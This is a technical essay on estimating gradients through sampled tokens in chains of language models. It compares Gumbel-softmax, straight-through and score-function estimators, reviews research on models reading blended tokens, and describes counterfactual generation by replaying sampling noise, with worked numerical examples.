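A recent use of the same Taylor estimate on language models shows how much the two kinds of success can differ. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a reward model, a language model that rates the steps of a written solution. The method estimates how much the rating would change if a neutral padding token replaced a given token, by multiplying the reward model's gradient by the difference between the two embeddings. These scores then determine which tokens get the most credit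 in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 40.3% accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems with the token scores and 28.8% with rewards for final answers alone.

But the method uses only the size of each score, not its sign. A version that kept the signs did worse, which Wu and colleagues suggest may be because positive and negative scores don't balance within a step. They also warn that gradient-based scores can be noisy or imprecise, so they give every token its whole step's rating as a base. A gain of 11.5 points is impressive for training, but it can't be evidence that the estimates correctly distinguish tokens that raised the rating from tokens that lowered it.

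## How does Gumbel-softmax make sampling differentiable, and at what cost?

The straight-through estimator measures the slope of B's score only at real tokens, so it misses how the score changes between them. Gumbel-softmax instead gives B a soft token, a blend of tokens that varies randomly from run to run. The relaxation temperature controls how close each blend is to a real token. Lowering it brings the average gradient closer to the true one but makes individual estimates vary more.

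### Sampling as a race

In the earlier examples, one random number u chose A's token by falling into an interval. The *Gumbel-max trick* gives every token its own random number instead. It draws u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 for each token, turns it into noise

g_i = −log(−log u_i)

and picks the token for which z_i + g_i is largest. Suppose the three draws for *yes*, *no* and *maybe* are about 0.44, 0.82 and 0.40. The noise is then 0.2, 1.6 and 0.1, the sums are 2.15, 2.29 and 0.10, and A sends *no*.

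This formula gives exactly the softmax probabilities. The quantity −log u_i behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. Adding the logit and taking the largest sum is the same as dividing each waiting time by exp(z_i) and taking the shortest. In the example, A's three options correspond to events with average rates of 7, 2 and 1, so the event for *Yes* happens first 7 times out of 10.

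The noise does not depend on the logits, so for fixed noise the token is a function of the logits alone. (This also makes it possible to compare two runs under the same noise.) The derivative is still useless, because the winner changes only at a tie. In 2016 two groups independently proposed the same remedy, which is to replace the choice of a winner with a softmax. They were Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*. The weight on token i becomes

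x_i = exp((z_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((z_j + g_j)/τ)

where τ is the relaxation temperature. B reads the resulting soft token. For fixed noise, every step from A's logits to B's score now has a derivative, and ordinary software can compute it.

The table uses the draw above and the linear score 0.9 x_yes + 0.1 x_no + 0.5 x_maybe. The exact gradient for the logit of *yes* is 0.14.

| Relaxation temperature | Blend of *yes*, *no*, *maybe* | Estimate for the logit of *yes* |
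|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44, 0.51, 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.19, 0.81, 0.00 | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00003 |

The relaxation temperature τ is separate from the system's sampling temperature T. If the system samples at T = 0.5, the logits in the formula must be z/0.5, whatever the value of τ. Truncation is also applied to the logits, by setting those of discarded tokens to minus infinity.

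### Bias at high temperature, variance at low

Maddison and colleagues prove that at every relaxation temperature, each token receives the largest weight with exactly its original probability. However, the average weights differ from these probabilities, and Jang and colleagues illustrate that the averages approach an even split as the temperature rises.

With only two messages, we can calculate the effect on the gradient. Let A send *yes* with probability 0.7 and *no* with probability 0.3, and let B's score be 0.1 + 0.8x, where x is the weight on *yes*. The exact gradient for the logit of *yes* is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168. One relaxed run gives the estimate

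0.8 × x(1 − x) / τ

At τ = 1, the average weight on *yes* is 0.64 instead of 0.70, and the average estimate is 0.124, about a quarter too low. B is linear here, so the blending causes all of this error.

At τ = 0.1, the average gradient estimate is 0.167, which is almost right. But x(1 − x) is close to zero unless the two noisy scores are nearly tied, and dividing by τ multiplies it by ten. About 90% of the average therefore comes from the roughly 12% of runs in which the winning option gets less than 95% of the weight. For small τ, the variance in this example is about 0.022/τ − 0.028, so halving an already low temperature roughly doubles the variance.

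| Estimator | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.124 | 0.004 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.5 | 0.152 | 0.020 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.196 |
| Score function, control value 0.66 | 0.168 | 0.022 |

The relaxation helps little for a single choice like this. Its estimates scatter about as much as the score-function estimator's at τ = 0.5 and nine times as much at τ = 0.1, and they are also biased. The relaxation does better on long messages because B's output has zero slope with respect to any token that doesn't affect it, so those tokens add no noise. If only the first of 100 independent tokens affects B's output, the variances of the relaxed estimates in the table stay the same, unlike the score-function estimator's.

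Jang and colleagues handle the trade-off in training by starting at a high temperature and gradually lowering it, to 0.5 in one of their experiments. Attribution is done on a fixed model, so there is no training run over which to lower the temperature. One has to pick a temperature, and it makes sense to repeat the calculation at several. If an attribution changes sign between τ = 1 and τ = 0.5, it is hard to trust the result at either temperature.

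*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* measures this trade-off on a random walk whose exact gradient is known. The walk moves up by 1 with probability p and down by 1 otherwise, so its average position after t steps is t(2p − 1), and the derivative with respect to p is 2t. With p = 0.4 and up to 50 steps, the average estimate at τ = 0.1 stayed close to the exact value, but single estimates varied enormously. At τ = 1, single estimates clustered tightly around an average that moved further from the exact value with every step. The two-option formula puts that average about 32% too low at every step, which gives 68 instead of 100 after 50 steps. A temperature of 0.5 was a reasonable compromise in this case. However, the walk's steps are independent and simply add up, so its gradient is much easier to estimate than one through text.

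Early evidence from neural networks is also favourable, although it comes from training. Jang and colleagues trained networks to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, passing the information through 10-way choices. The test loss was 73.1 with the score function, 61.8 with straight-through and 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax, where lower is better. They used real discrete choices for testing, so at least some of what the networks had learned carried over. Maddison and colleagues found their version sometimes better and sometimes worse than a strong score-function method. They also say that summing over all the discrete options is always better when it is feasible.

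### Keeping the real token in the forward pass

Jang and colleagues also proposed a *straight-through* version, in which B reads the token with the largest weight and the software uses the derivative of the blend in the backward pass. The largest weight falls on each token with exactly the probability A assigns it, so the forward run is an ordinary run of the chain. This version differs from the plain straight-through estimator only in taking the backward derivative from that run's noisy blend instead of from A's probabilities.

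This version still takes B's slopes at real tokens, so it has the same weakness as the plain estimator. If we again add the curve x(1 − x)(2x − 1) to B's score, the exact gradient stays at 0.168.

| Relaxation temperature | B reads the blend | B reads the real token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | −0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.168 | −0.042 |

When B receives blends, the near-ties sample the slope of its score from *no* to *yes*. At low temperature they cover that range evenly, and the average slope across it equals the real difference between the two scores, whatever the shape of the curve. The straight-through version uses only the slopes at the two ends. Both are −0.2 here, so the estimate has the wrong sign at every temperature, and lowering the temperature makes it slightly worse.

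The fully soft version therefore describes the running system better, but only when averaged over many noisy runs at low temperature. Each run gives B an input that never occurs in use. At high temperature, even the average describes a smoothed chain instead of the running system.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, give a general bound on the bias of the straight-through version. The difference between the average estimate and the exact gradient is at most

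C × (average distance between hard and soft embeddings) + a term of order τ + a term of order Σ

where Σ is the variance of the token embeddings under A's probabilities. The proof assumes that the score has a bounded second derivative, and that its gradient changes at a limited rate everywhere between the embeddings. It considers one token, sampled independently of the others. As an upper bound, it can't establish that a particular estimate is badly biased.

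Zhu and colleagues conclude that the bias does not vanish as the temperature approaches zero unless the model is completely certain. The example is consistent with this, but part of their proof sketch seems wrong. They claim that the distance between the hard and soft embeddings stays above zero, but for fixed noise it shrinks to zero as the temperature does. In the draw that selected *no*, the weight on other tokens was 0.49 at τ = 1, 0.19 at τ = 0.1 and less than a millionth at τ = 0.01. The bias can persist because C includes the largest derivative of the soft embedding, which grows in proportion to 1/τ and cancels the shrinking distance.

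They prefer to leave out the noise and feed the next network the average embedding under the model's probabilities, so the estimate has no variance. They prove that if the top token has probability 1 − ε, the score changes by at most order ε, which they call negligible for a confident model. This is less reassuring for attribution, because the bound applies to the score and not its gradient, and the exact gradient at the sampling step also shrinks in proportion to ε.

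Suppose *yes* has probability 0.99 and B's score is 0.1 + 0.8x + 2x(1 − x). If B reads the average embedding instead of a sampled token, the expected score changes by only 0.02, but the gradient changes from its exact value of 0.008 to −0.011. A small error in the score can therefore be larger than the influence being measured.

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on image generators. They explain that changing a few tokens usually leaves an image looking much the same, whereas a small change to a sentence often makes it ungrammatical or meaningless.

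### What a link between two language models needs

All of these calculations assume that a gradient can travel from B's input to A's logits. In a chain of two language models, that requires several things:

- The software needs the weights of both models. An interface that accepts only text cannot accept a blend.
- Both models need the same vocabulary, or a mapping between the two. If A has *unsigned* as one token and B splits it into *un* and *signed*, a blend containing 40% *unsigned* would have to be one position long and two positions long at once.
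- The message needs a rule for when it ends. A normally stops by sampling an end marker, but a soft token may put a weight of 0.3 on that marker, which leaves the message partly finished.
- The hardware must hold the intermediate values of A's whole generation as well as B's reading of it.
- No parser, search engine or other program may stand between the calls. A program that extracts a field or executes code needs actual characters.

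The second requirement has already caused difficulty in practice. In *UniRL*, Mao, Yang and Shou (2025) trained models that both generate images and answer questions about them. One, Show-o, uses the same image tokens for both tasks, and a gradient can pass from the answer back to the generator. Another, Janus, generates images as discrete tokens but reads them through a separate vision network. Mao and colleagues report that gradients can technically pass between the two forms but cannot meaningfully guide the tokens, and that training often became unstable.

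*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) offers one solution to the problem of length. Its system writes a short program in a language of learned tokens, and a second network executes it one token at a time. Every program has the same number of positions, but the vocabulary includes a *skip* token. If skip has weight s at some position, the new result is s times the previous result plus (1 − s) times the result of executing the instruction. With s = 0.3, the instruction has 70% of its full effect. An ordinary language model has no comparable way to give a word partial effect, so a relaxed text channel would need an extra mechanism, such as a gate on how much B attends to each position.

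The memory requirement comes from backpropagation. A transformer can process fixed text in one parallel pass, but when each soft token depends on the one before, the software has to generate them in order and keep the values from every step until the backward pass. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* describes the same problem in long simulations and points to forward-mode differentiation as an alternative. This method computes derivatives during the run, so it doesn't need to store those values. The computation it requires grows with the number of inputs, so it would suit a question about one component of A but not a ranking of 100,000 components.

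### When each soft token feeds the next

Relaxing a longer message also changes A's own input, because A computes its next logits from a blend of several words instead of one sampled word.

Blending words at each position can lose the agreement between them. Suppose A writes either "approve, complete" or "reject, fraudulent", each half the time. If every position holds an even blend, the message is half "approve" and half "reject", followed by half "complete" and half "fraudulent". Those weights also allow "approve, fraudulent", which A never writes. At low temperature, the first blend is usually close to one word, so the second can follow from it. The exceptions are near-ties between words, which contribute most of the gradient.

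Low temperature creates a different problem when an influence passes through several choices in succession. In the two-message example, about 12% of runs at τ = 0.1 were near-ties. With five such choices and independent ties, all five ties occur together in about one run in 35,000. Those runs have very large gradients, and nearly all the others have almost none. A sample of a few hundred runs would probably contain none of them, so the influence would appear to be zero. Raising the temperature avoids this but brings back the bias. If each of the five choices reduced the derivative by the 26% found at τ = 1, only 22% of it would remain.

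*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* reports a failure of this kind in a simulated epidemic among 2,000 people, where each infection depends on earlier ones. When everybody could infect everybody else, all the methods agreed well with the reference values, including Gumbel-softmax at τ = 0.1. When each person met only about 0.5% of the others, the Gumbel-softmax gradients were far too small and tended to vanish, while those of the plain straight-through estimator exploded by orders of magnitude. The unbiased method for discrete programs by Arya and colleagues stayed close to the reference values throughout. Those values were themselves estimates, obtained by rerunning the simulation with slightly changed inputs. A message that one model writes and another reads resembles the sparse network more than the dense one, because particular tokens matter.

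### Networks that learn to exchange symbols

Researchers used relaxed channels before they began chaining language models. Foerster and colleagues (2016) trained networks to communicate through a channel that was continuous during training and discrete in use. Havrylov and Titov (2017) compared straight-through Gumbel-softmax with REINFORCE for networks learning to send each other sequences of symbols. In such work the receiver learns together with the sender, so training can shape how it responds to blends.

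Even joint training does not guarantee that the soft and hard versions of a system behave alike. *GeoMotionGPT* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn human movements into tokens that a language model can read, from a vocabulary of 512. With straight-through Gumbel-softmax, the network used the whole vocabulary. When Ye and colleagues removed the straight-through step, so that training used only blends of tokens, training became unstable in its late stages and 323 of the 512 tokens went unused. They train the network and the language model in separate stages, so no gradient passes from the language model to the network.

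Macfarlane and colleagues avoid the mismatch by keeping the blends. Their system improves a program by following gradients through the second network, then runs the optimised program in its soft form. They chose not to convert it to real tokens first because the final run would then differ from the one they had optimised. The gradient therefore applies to the program that runs. A chain whose calls exchange readable text can't do this.

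*UniRL* comes closer to a chain of calls. It trains Show-o, a model that generates an image as a series of discrete tokens, then takes the image and a question as input and generates an answer. The training software computes logits for the image tokens in an additional pass and applies straight-through Gumbel-softmax to them. Training can then use errors in the answer to adjust the part of the model that generated the image. Training on the correct answers raised the score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their descriptions, from 0.60 to 0.77, while reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 0.71.

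However, the GRPO run also passes its gradients through the relaxed image tokens, so this comparison does not test Gumbel-softmax against policy gradients. The two runs differ in what they reward. Training on correct answers also reduced the model's accuracy in naming a single object in an image from 0.99 to 0.08, which Mao and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

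## Does a language model treat a blend of tokens as it treats a real token?

The fully soft version of Gumbel-softmax takes its gradient from call B's response to blends, which B never receives in normal use. If B handles a blend much as it handles the real tokens in it, that response can help predict what a different token would have done. Otherwise, the gradient describes B's behaviour on meaningless input. The most relevant evidence comes from research on reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Several groups have fed blends back into these models in place of real tokens.

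### Soft Thinking

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, introduced a version that needs no training. At each step of the reasoning, the model's next input is the average embedding under its own probabilities:

ẽ = Σ_k p_k e_k

The software keeps only the 10 or 15 most probable tokens and rescales their weights. It adds no noise and goes back to ordinary tokens for the answer.

In the notation of the running example, the justification relies on approximating the average score over real tokens, Σ_i p_i f_i, by the score after the blend, f(p). The two are equal if the score is linear in the weights, which also makes the straight-through estimator exact. Zhang and colleagues apply the approximation at every step, so errors can build up over thousands of steps.

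Zhang and colleagues also warn that blends lie outside the distribution of inputs the model was trained on, and that long reasoning on them can collapse into repetition. Their remedy, *Cold Stop*, ends the reasoning once the model has been very confident for a set number of steps in a row. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, Cold Stop raised accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 73.3% to 83.3%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the weights in the blend. When the five most probable tokens had equal weights, the model solved two of the 30 problems and usually ran almost to the length limit.

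The original Soft Thinking paper reports that blends beat ordinary sampled reasoning, but two later studies did not find this. On AIME 2024 with QwQ-32B, the original paper reports 83.3% for blends and 76.9% for sampled tokens. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.7% for blends and 77.9% for sampled tokens, and *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports about 76% and 77.3%. The original figures come from the best-performing combination of several settings, and choosing the best can easily add a problem or two out of 30. The model still solves about three quarters of these problems when it reads blends, which matters more for attribution than which method wins.

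### Which token in a blend drives the next prediction

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model uses all the tokens in a blend. They collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on AIME problems. At each step they examined, they ran the model on the whole blend, on its most probable token alone, and on its second most probable token alone. They compared the predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest when two distributions have no tokens in common.

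The divergence between the blend and its top token was mostly close to zero, while the divergence between the blend and its second token was often close to the maximum. In most blends the top token has nearly all the weight, so a model that let each token influence its output in proportion to its weight would produce a similar result. The same divergences would be striking if the two tokens had similar weights.

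In a further experiment on this problem, Wu and colleagues picked steps where the top two tokens led to very different predictions and blended them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They then applied the *logit lens*, which uses the model's final step to convert the hidden states of earlier layers into token probabilities. In the first two or three layers, the blend's top predictions increasingly overlapped with those that each token produced alone. In later layers, the overlap rose to 100% for the first token and fell for the second. The first token had both the larger weight and the higher probability in context, so the experiment doesn't show which of these advantages caused the result.

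Wu and colleagues conclude that plain Soft Thinking behaves much like greedy decoding. The sequence of top tokens in a soft run resembled the greedy text far more than ordinary sampled text did. The resemblance weakened as the text went on, because at some steps the other tokens in the blend changed the prediction.

They then added Gumbel noise to the blends, at a relaxation temperature of 0.5. These are average accuracies over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

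| Model | Greedy tokens | Sampled tokens | Plain blends | Blends with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.8 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 84.6 |

(These averages come from the eight scores for each method. The paper's own printed averages differ from them in three cases, by up to 1.2 points.)

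Adding Gumbel noise recovers everything that plain blends lost and gains one to two points over sampled tokens. This is consistent with the top token dominating, because the noise makes each token the top one exactly as often as ordinary sampling would choose it. The small gain over sampled tokens could come from the other tokens in the blend, or from Wu and colleagues choosing the relaxation temperature for its good results.

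### How soft the blends really are

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared how models internally process blends and real tokens. Every 50 steps of a soft run, they ran the model with the current blend and again with that blend replaced by its most probable token, leaving all earlier blends in place. They did this with QwQ-32B and Qwen2-1.5B, and repeated it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

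| | Qwen2-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of hidden states | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Entropy of the blend's weights (nats) | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two hidden states point in the same direction. Using the logit lens on QwQ-32B, they also found a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.0001 in the middle layers and at most about 0.1 elsewhere, with the largest values in the first and last layers. A divergence of 0.1 is not negligible at the last layer, since it is roughly the difference between a 90% and a 72% chance of the same token. The tiny values in the middle layers are harder to interpret, because the logit lens gives broad, uncertain distributions there for real tokens too.

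The low entropies explain much of the similarity. An entropy of 0.18 corresponds to a blend of two tokens with weights of about 0.955 and 0.045, while the probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the running example have an entropy of 0.80. If a network responded to every token in proportion to its weight, and the two tokens produced hidden states of equal length at right angles, the cosine similarity between the 0.955 blend and its top token would still be 0.999. The measured similarities therefore don't distinguish a model that ignores the minor tokens from one that responds to them in proportion to their weights. Many of the blends also contain nothing worth exploring. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found mixtures of punctuation marks or prepositions, and few that combined two different ideas.

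To rule out an effect of the peaked weights, they gave the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weights. They report that, in the middle layers, the hidden states still came close to those for the most probable token. Equal weights don't indicate which token was most probable, so if the measure is sensitive enough, the model must be using the surrounding text to select that token.

Weighting three tokens equally lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 97.1% to 94.0% and made its texts about a quarter longer. That is a much smaller loss than the near-total failure Zhang and colleagues saw with five tokens on AIME. The MATH-500 problems were easier, and the run also used a rule that stops the blending when the model becomes confident, so some of the reasoning may have used ordinary tokens.

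Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the collapse to pretraining, which trains a model to predict one next token. In Pythia-1B, a small model with published training checkpoints, predictions after equal blends of random tokens became more certain as training went on, while a copy with random weights stayed maximally uncertain. But a network with random weights can't make confident predictions after real tokens either, so the comparison shows only that trained models make confident predictions, not that they discard part of the input.

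### Training on soft tokens

Models might learn to use blends if they were trained with them. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of reasoning. *Hard* training used sampled tokens. *Soft* training used blends and added random noise, about a third as large as a typical embedding, to their embeddings. *Fuzzy* training added the same noise to embeddings that almost exactly matched those of real tokens.

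They tested every model with each kind of input. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained and tested on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the accuracies were:

| Training | Hard tokens, one attempt | Soft tokens, one attempt | Hard tokens, best of 32 | Soft tokens, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 68.4 | 96.8 | 94.9 |
| Hard | 75.9 | 75.7 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Fuzzy | 76.7 | 75.1 | 97.4 | 93.5 |
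| Soft | 77.2 | 74.5 | 97.9 | 94.2 |

"Best of 32" counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. Hard tokens work better in every row, even after soft training, and Butt and colleagues generally found the same across their models and tests. With one attempt, the gap is at most three points. In the 32-attempt columns, the hard tokens were sampled at temperature 1 and the blends used a temperature of 0.5 plus noise, so the attempts also differed in how random they were.

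The noise also tests how the models handle input that matches no real token. Adding it to nearly real tokens lowered the untrained 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 70.5% to 69.3%, but lowered the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's from 82.6% to 69.3%. So tolerance for points between tokens differs across models, even within a family. Tolerance for random noise is also weak evidence about blends, because in a space of thousands of dimensions, random noise hardly moves an embedding towards any particular other token, whereas blending moves it directly towards the tokens being mixed in.

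Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, trained models on blends with Gumbel noise. They compared these models, tested on blends, with models trained and tested on hard tokens. Averaged over three models and five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on blends scored 0.13 points higher on one attempt and 2.19 points higher on the best of 32. The main results include these models only when tested on blends, so they don't show whether the models would have done better with hard tokens, as those of Butt and colleagues did. The models trained on hard tokens lost less than one point on average when they read blends instead.

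Zheng and colleagues used a relaxation temperature of 0.1, at which most blends are close to real tokens. Training collapsed when they raised the temperature to 0.25, which makes the blends softer, or when they kept the improbable tokens that top-p at 0.95 would have removed. They suspect that training had pushed the blends out of the region of embeddings the model had learned to handle. Attribution doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause the same collapse. Wu and colleagues ran fixed models at a temperature of 0.5 without trouble.

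Both training methods use the score-function estimator. The added noise gives each soft token a known probability density, and training multiplies the gradient of the log density by the reward. Neither method sends the reward's gradient back through the blends, so their success is not evidence that such a gradient would be accurate. Butt and colleagues mention that option but set it aside because of its technical and memory demands.

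Networks that read continuous inputs from the start of training behave differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied small networks that feed their own last hidden state back as the next input while searching a graph. Two-layer networks trained this way from scratch answered 96.0% of questions correctly, but 30.9% without the fed-back states. Their intermediate states also represented several possible next steps at once. A pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned for a similar task scored 99.0% with or without the states. The tendency to settle on one token therefore seems to come from how language models are usually trained, and an ordinary chain uses models trained that way.

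### A gradient through a model that follows the leading token

These findings are fairly reassuring for a surrogate's forward pass, because a model that reads blends usually stays coherent and makes predictions close to those for the leading token. They are less reassuring for the gradient, which depends on how the output responds to the weights on the other tokens. If the model ignores those weights, the gradient gives almost no information about the effect those tokens would have had as real messages.

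The chain with two messages shows the size of the problem. A sends *yes* with probability 0.7 and *no* with probability 0.3, and B's scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Let x be the weight on *yes* in a blend, and suppose that B's score is

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.8 / (1 + exp(−20(x − 0.5)))

This curve gives the correct scores for real tokens, to three decimal places, and switches quickly from one score to the other around an even blend. At x = 0.6, the score is 0.80. The curve is invented, but it behaves as Wu and colleagues describe.

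| What B reads | B's average score | Average estimate for the logit of *yes* | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tokens, exact gradient | 0.66 | 0.168 | |
| Real tokens, straight-through | 0.66 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| The average embedding | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Gumbel-softmax blends, τ = 1 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.083 |

The straight-through estimate is close to zero because B's score is flat near both real tokens. In the earlier example of a curve between tokens, the estimate had the wrong sign. The average embedding, which Zhu and colleagues preferred for their image generators, gives nearly the same score as a greedy chain and about a third of the correct gradient.

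Gumbel-softmax gives a much better average estimate. The noise makes *no* the leading token in 30% of runs, and occasional near-ties show how B's score changes between the two words. Because B switches so quickly, a blend affects it as a sharper blend would affect a linear B. With a linear B and τ = 1, the average estimate was 0.124 and the variance 0.004. Here the average is almost exact, but the variance is about twenty times higher, and nearly four times that of the score-function estimator with a control value, so a reliable estimate takes many more runs.

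The slope is even less informative at the blends the models produced in these studies. With weights of 0.96 and 0.04, this B's score differs from its score after a real *yes* by about 0.00004, and its slope is about 500 times smaller than the true difference between the two messages. A linear B's score would differ by 0.032, and its slope would be exactly right. Both outputs are close to the output for the leading token, so measuring closeness can't distinguish a useless gradient from a perfect one. A useful measurement would divide the change in output by the minor token's weight, then compare the result with the change when that token replaces the leading one entirely.

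None of the five studies makes that comparison or measures the accuracy of a gradient between two calls. In all five, a model reads blends of its own predictions, so the token with the largest weight is also the one the model predicts as most likely at that position. In a chain, A sets the weights and B reads the blend after a different prompt. If context helps determine which token dominates the blend, as the equal-weight experiments suggest, B may process it as a token to which A gave a low probability, and even the forward pass would then be based on the wrong message.

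## Can a change be followed through while the tokens stay real?

We can learn what a different message would have done without making call B read a blend. We change something inside call A, have A write a second message in ordinary tokens, and run B on each message. Because A samples at random, its two messages would usually differ even if nothing inside it had changed. Using the same random numbers both times removes that difference.

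### Replaying the noise

The Gumbel-max trick picks the token with the largest sum of logit and random noise. In the draw described earlier, the noise for *yes*, *no* and *maybe* was 0.2, 1.6 and 0.1, and *no* beat *yes* by 0.147. With this noise held fixed, A still sends *no* if the logit for *yes* is raised by up to 0.147. If it is raised further, A sends *yes* and the final score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, with B responding to a real message in both cases.

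To replay the noise exactly, the system must have recorded it. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random-number generator before each token. This means storing a few numbers per token instead of one noise value for every item in the vocabulary. Restarting from the original seed isn't enough if the replay begins partway through a text, because the generator must be in the state it had at that position.

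Without a recording, one has to infer the noise from the text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this for each position in three steps:

1. Draw the winning sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ_j exp(z_j), which is 2.30 in the example.
2. Draw the sum for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its own logit and cut off at the winning sum.
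3. Subtract the logits, which leaves the noise.

The result is one of many sets of noise that could have produced the text. Among draws in which A sends *no*, about 10% switch to *yes* when the logit of *yes* rises by 0.147, and half need a rise of more than 0.89. The threshold of 0.147 therefore applies only to the recorded draw, and knowing only that A sent *no* gives a distribution of thresholds.

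### From jumps to the exact gradient

If the logit for *yes* rises by a very small amount ε, the noise turns *no* into *yes* in a fraction 0.14ε of all runs and *maybe* into *yes* in a fraction 0.07ε. These switching rates are the products of the two tokens' probabilities, 0.2 × 0.7 and 0.1 × 0.7. The final score rises by 0.8 when *no* becomes *yes* and by 0.4 when *maybe* does, so the expected score changes at the rate

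0.14 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.4 = 0.14

This is the exact gradient, obtained from differences between real scores and without any slope inside B.

Waiting for the rare runs that switch would take too long. The method of Arya and colleagues instead calculates the probability of a switch and then makes the switch. Their software stores three things for each quantity in a program: its value, its ordinary derivative, and an alternative value with a weight. For a token, the ordinary derivative is zero. If A sent *no*, the alternative is *yes*, and its weight is the switching rate divided by the probability of *no*, which is 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.7. B reads both tokens, and the estimate is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The estimate is 0.28 if A sent *maybe* and 0 if it sent *yes*, so the average is 0.2 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.14.

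If the logit falls instead, only *yes* can switch, with a total weight of 0.3, and it becomes *no* twice as often as *maybe*. The average is again 0.14, but the variance is 0.011 instead of 0.051. The score-function estimator with a control value has a variance of 0.020, and B has to read only one message.

In a longer program, the alternative value becomes the input to the next step, which produces an alternative of its own. If the changed component is also active in B, a token in B's answer may switch as well. The software can ignore the case where both switch independently, because that has a probability of order ε². It must track which later changes follow from the same switch, so it tags each switch.

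For text, the extra computation comes from the number of places where a switch could happen. In the earlier example, the message has 100 independent tokens and B responds only to the first. Following a possible switch at every position gives a variance of 0.011, but B has to read about 70 extra messages. Averaging score-function estimates over the same number of readings would give a variance of about 0.03. Arya and colleagues usually avoid the extra work by *pruning*, which picks one of the possible switches at random in proportion to its weight. Here, pruning raises the variance to about 2.1, nearly the 2.2 of a single score-function estimate, and B still has to read a second message. In a real message, A would also have to rewrite everything after the switched token.

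The unbiased method also works forwards, for one component of A at a time. Arya and colleagues leave an unbiased backward version as an open problem, but they offer a smoothed version that runs backwards by replacing each jump with its average. They show that the straight-through estimator is a special case of this smoothed version.

For a single softmax choice, a short calculation gives an unbiased estimate that does run backwards. Suppose A sent token i. Draw another token j from the same probabilities, let B read both, and compute

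½ × (f_j − f_i) × (∂ log p_j/∂h − ∂ log p_i/∂h)

One backward pass through A then gives the estimate for every component h. This estimate is the average of the estimates for a rising and a falling logit. It is also the two-sample score-function estimator in which each sample's score is the other's control value. So for one token, following switches and weighting log-probabilities by scores can be the same calculation.

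### Running the second call on the likeliest alternatives

When a few tokens have most of the probability, it is wasteful to leave them to chance. *Partial enumeration* runs B on each of the likeliest tokens and samples only from the rest. In the example, B could always read *yes* and one of the other two tokens, chosen in proportion to their probabilities. The estimate for the logit of *yes* is then

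0.21 × 0.9 − 0.21 × (score after the other token)

which is 0.168 if the other token is *no* and 0.084 if it is *maybe*. The average is 0.14 and the variance only 0.0016, while two averaged score-function estimates have a variance of 0.010 for the same number of readings.

The method extends to longer messages because a gradient describes an infinitesimal change, so it requires only messages in which a single token is switched, followed by A's continuation from that point. With three alternatives at each of 100 positions, B reads 300 new messages instead of all 4^100 combinations of four options per position. Positions where A gives one token nearly all the probability contribute little, and most can be skipped. If the tokens left out at a position have a total probability of 1% and scores lie between 0 and 1, the derivative for any logit there is off by at most 0.01. But for a component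 that acts at every position, these errors can add up across the message.

*Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (Sornwanee, 2026) estimates the gradient with only one evaluation of the score. For d independent yes-or-no choices, an exact gradient takes 2^d evaluations and finite differences take about d. The method turns each choice's probability into a number, adds random noise, and picks *yes* if the sum is positive. It then multiplies the score by a weight for each choice. Each weight shrinks to zero as its sum approaches zero, so the weighted score doesn't jump where the choice flips, and ordinary differentiation gives the correct gradient on average.

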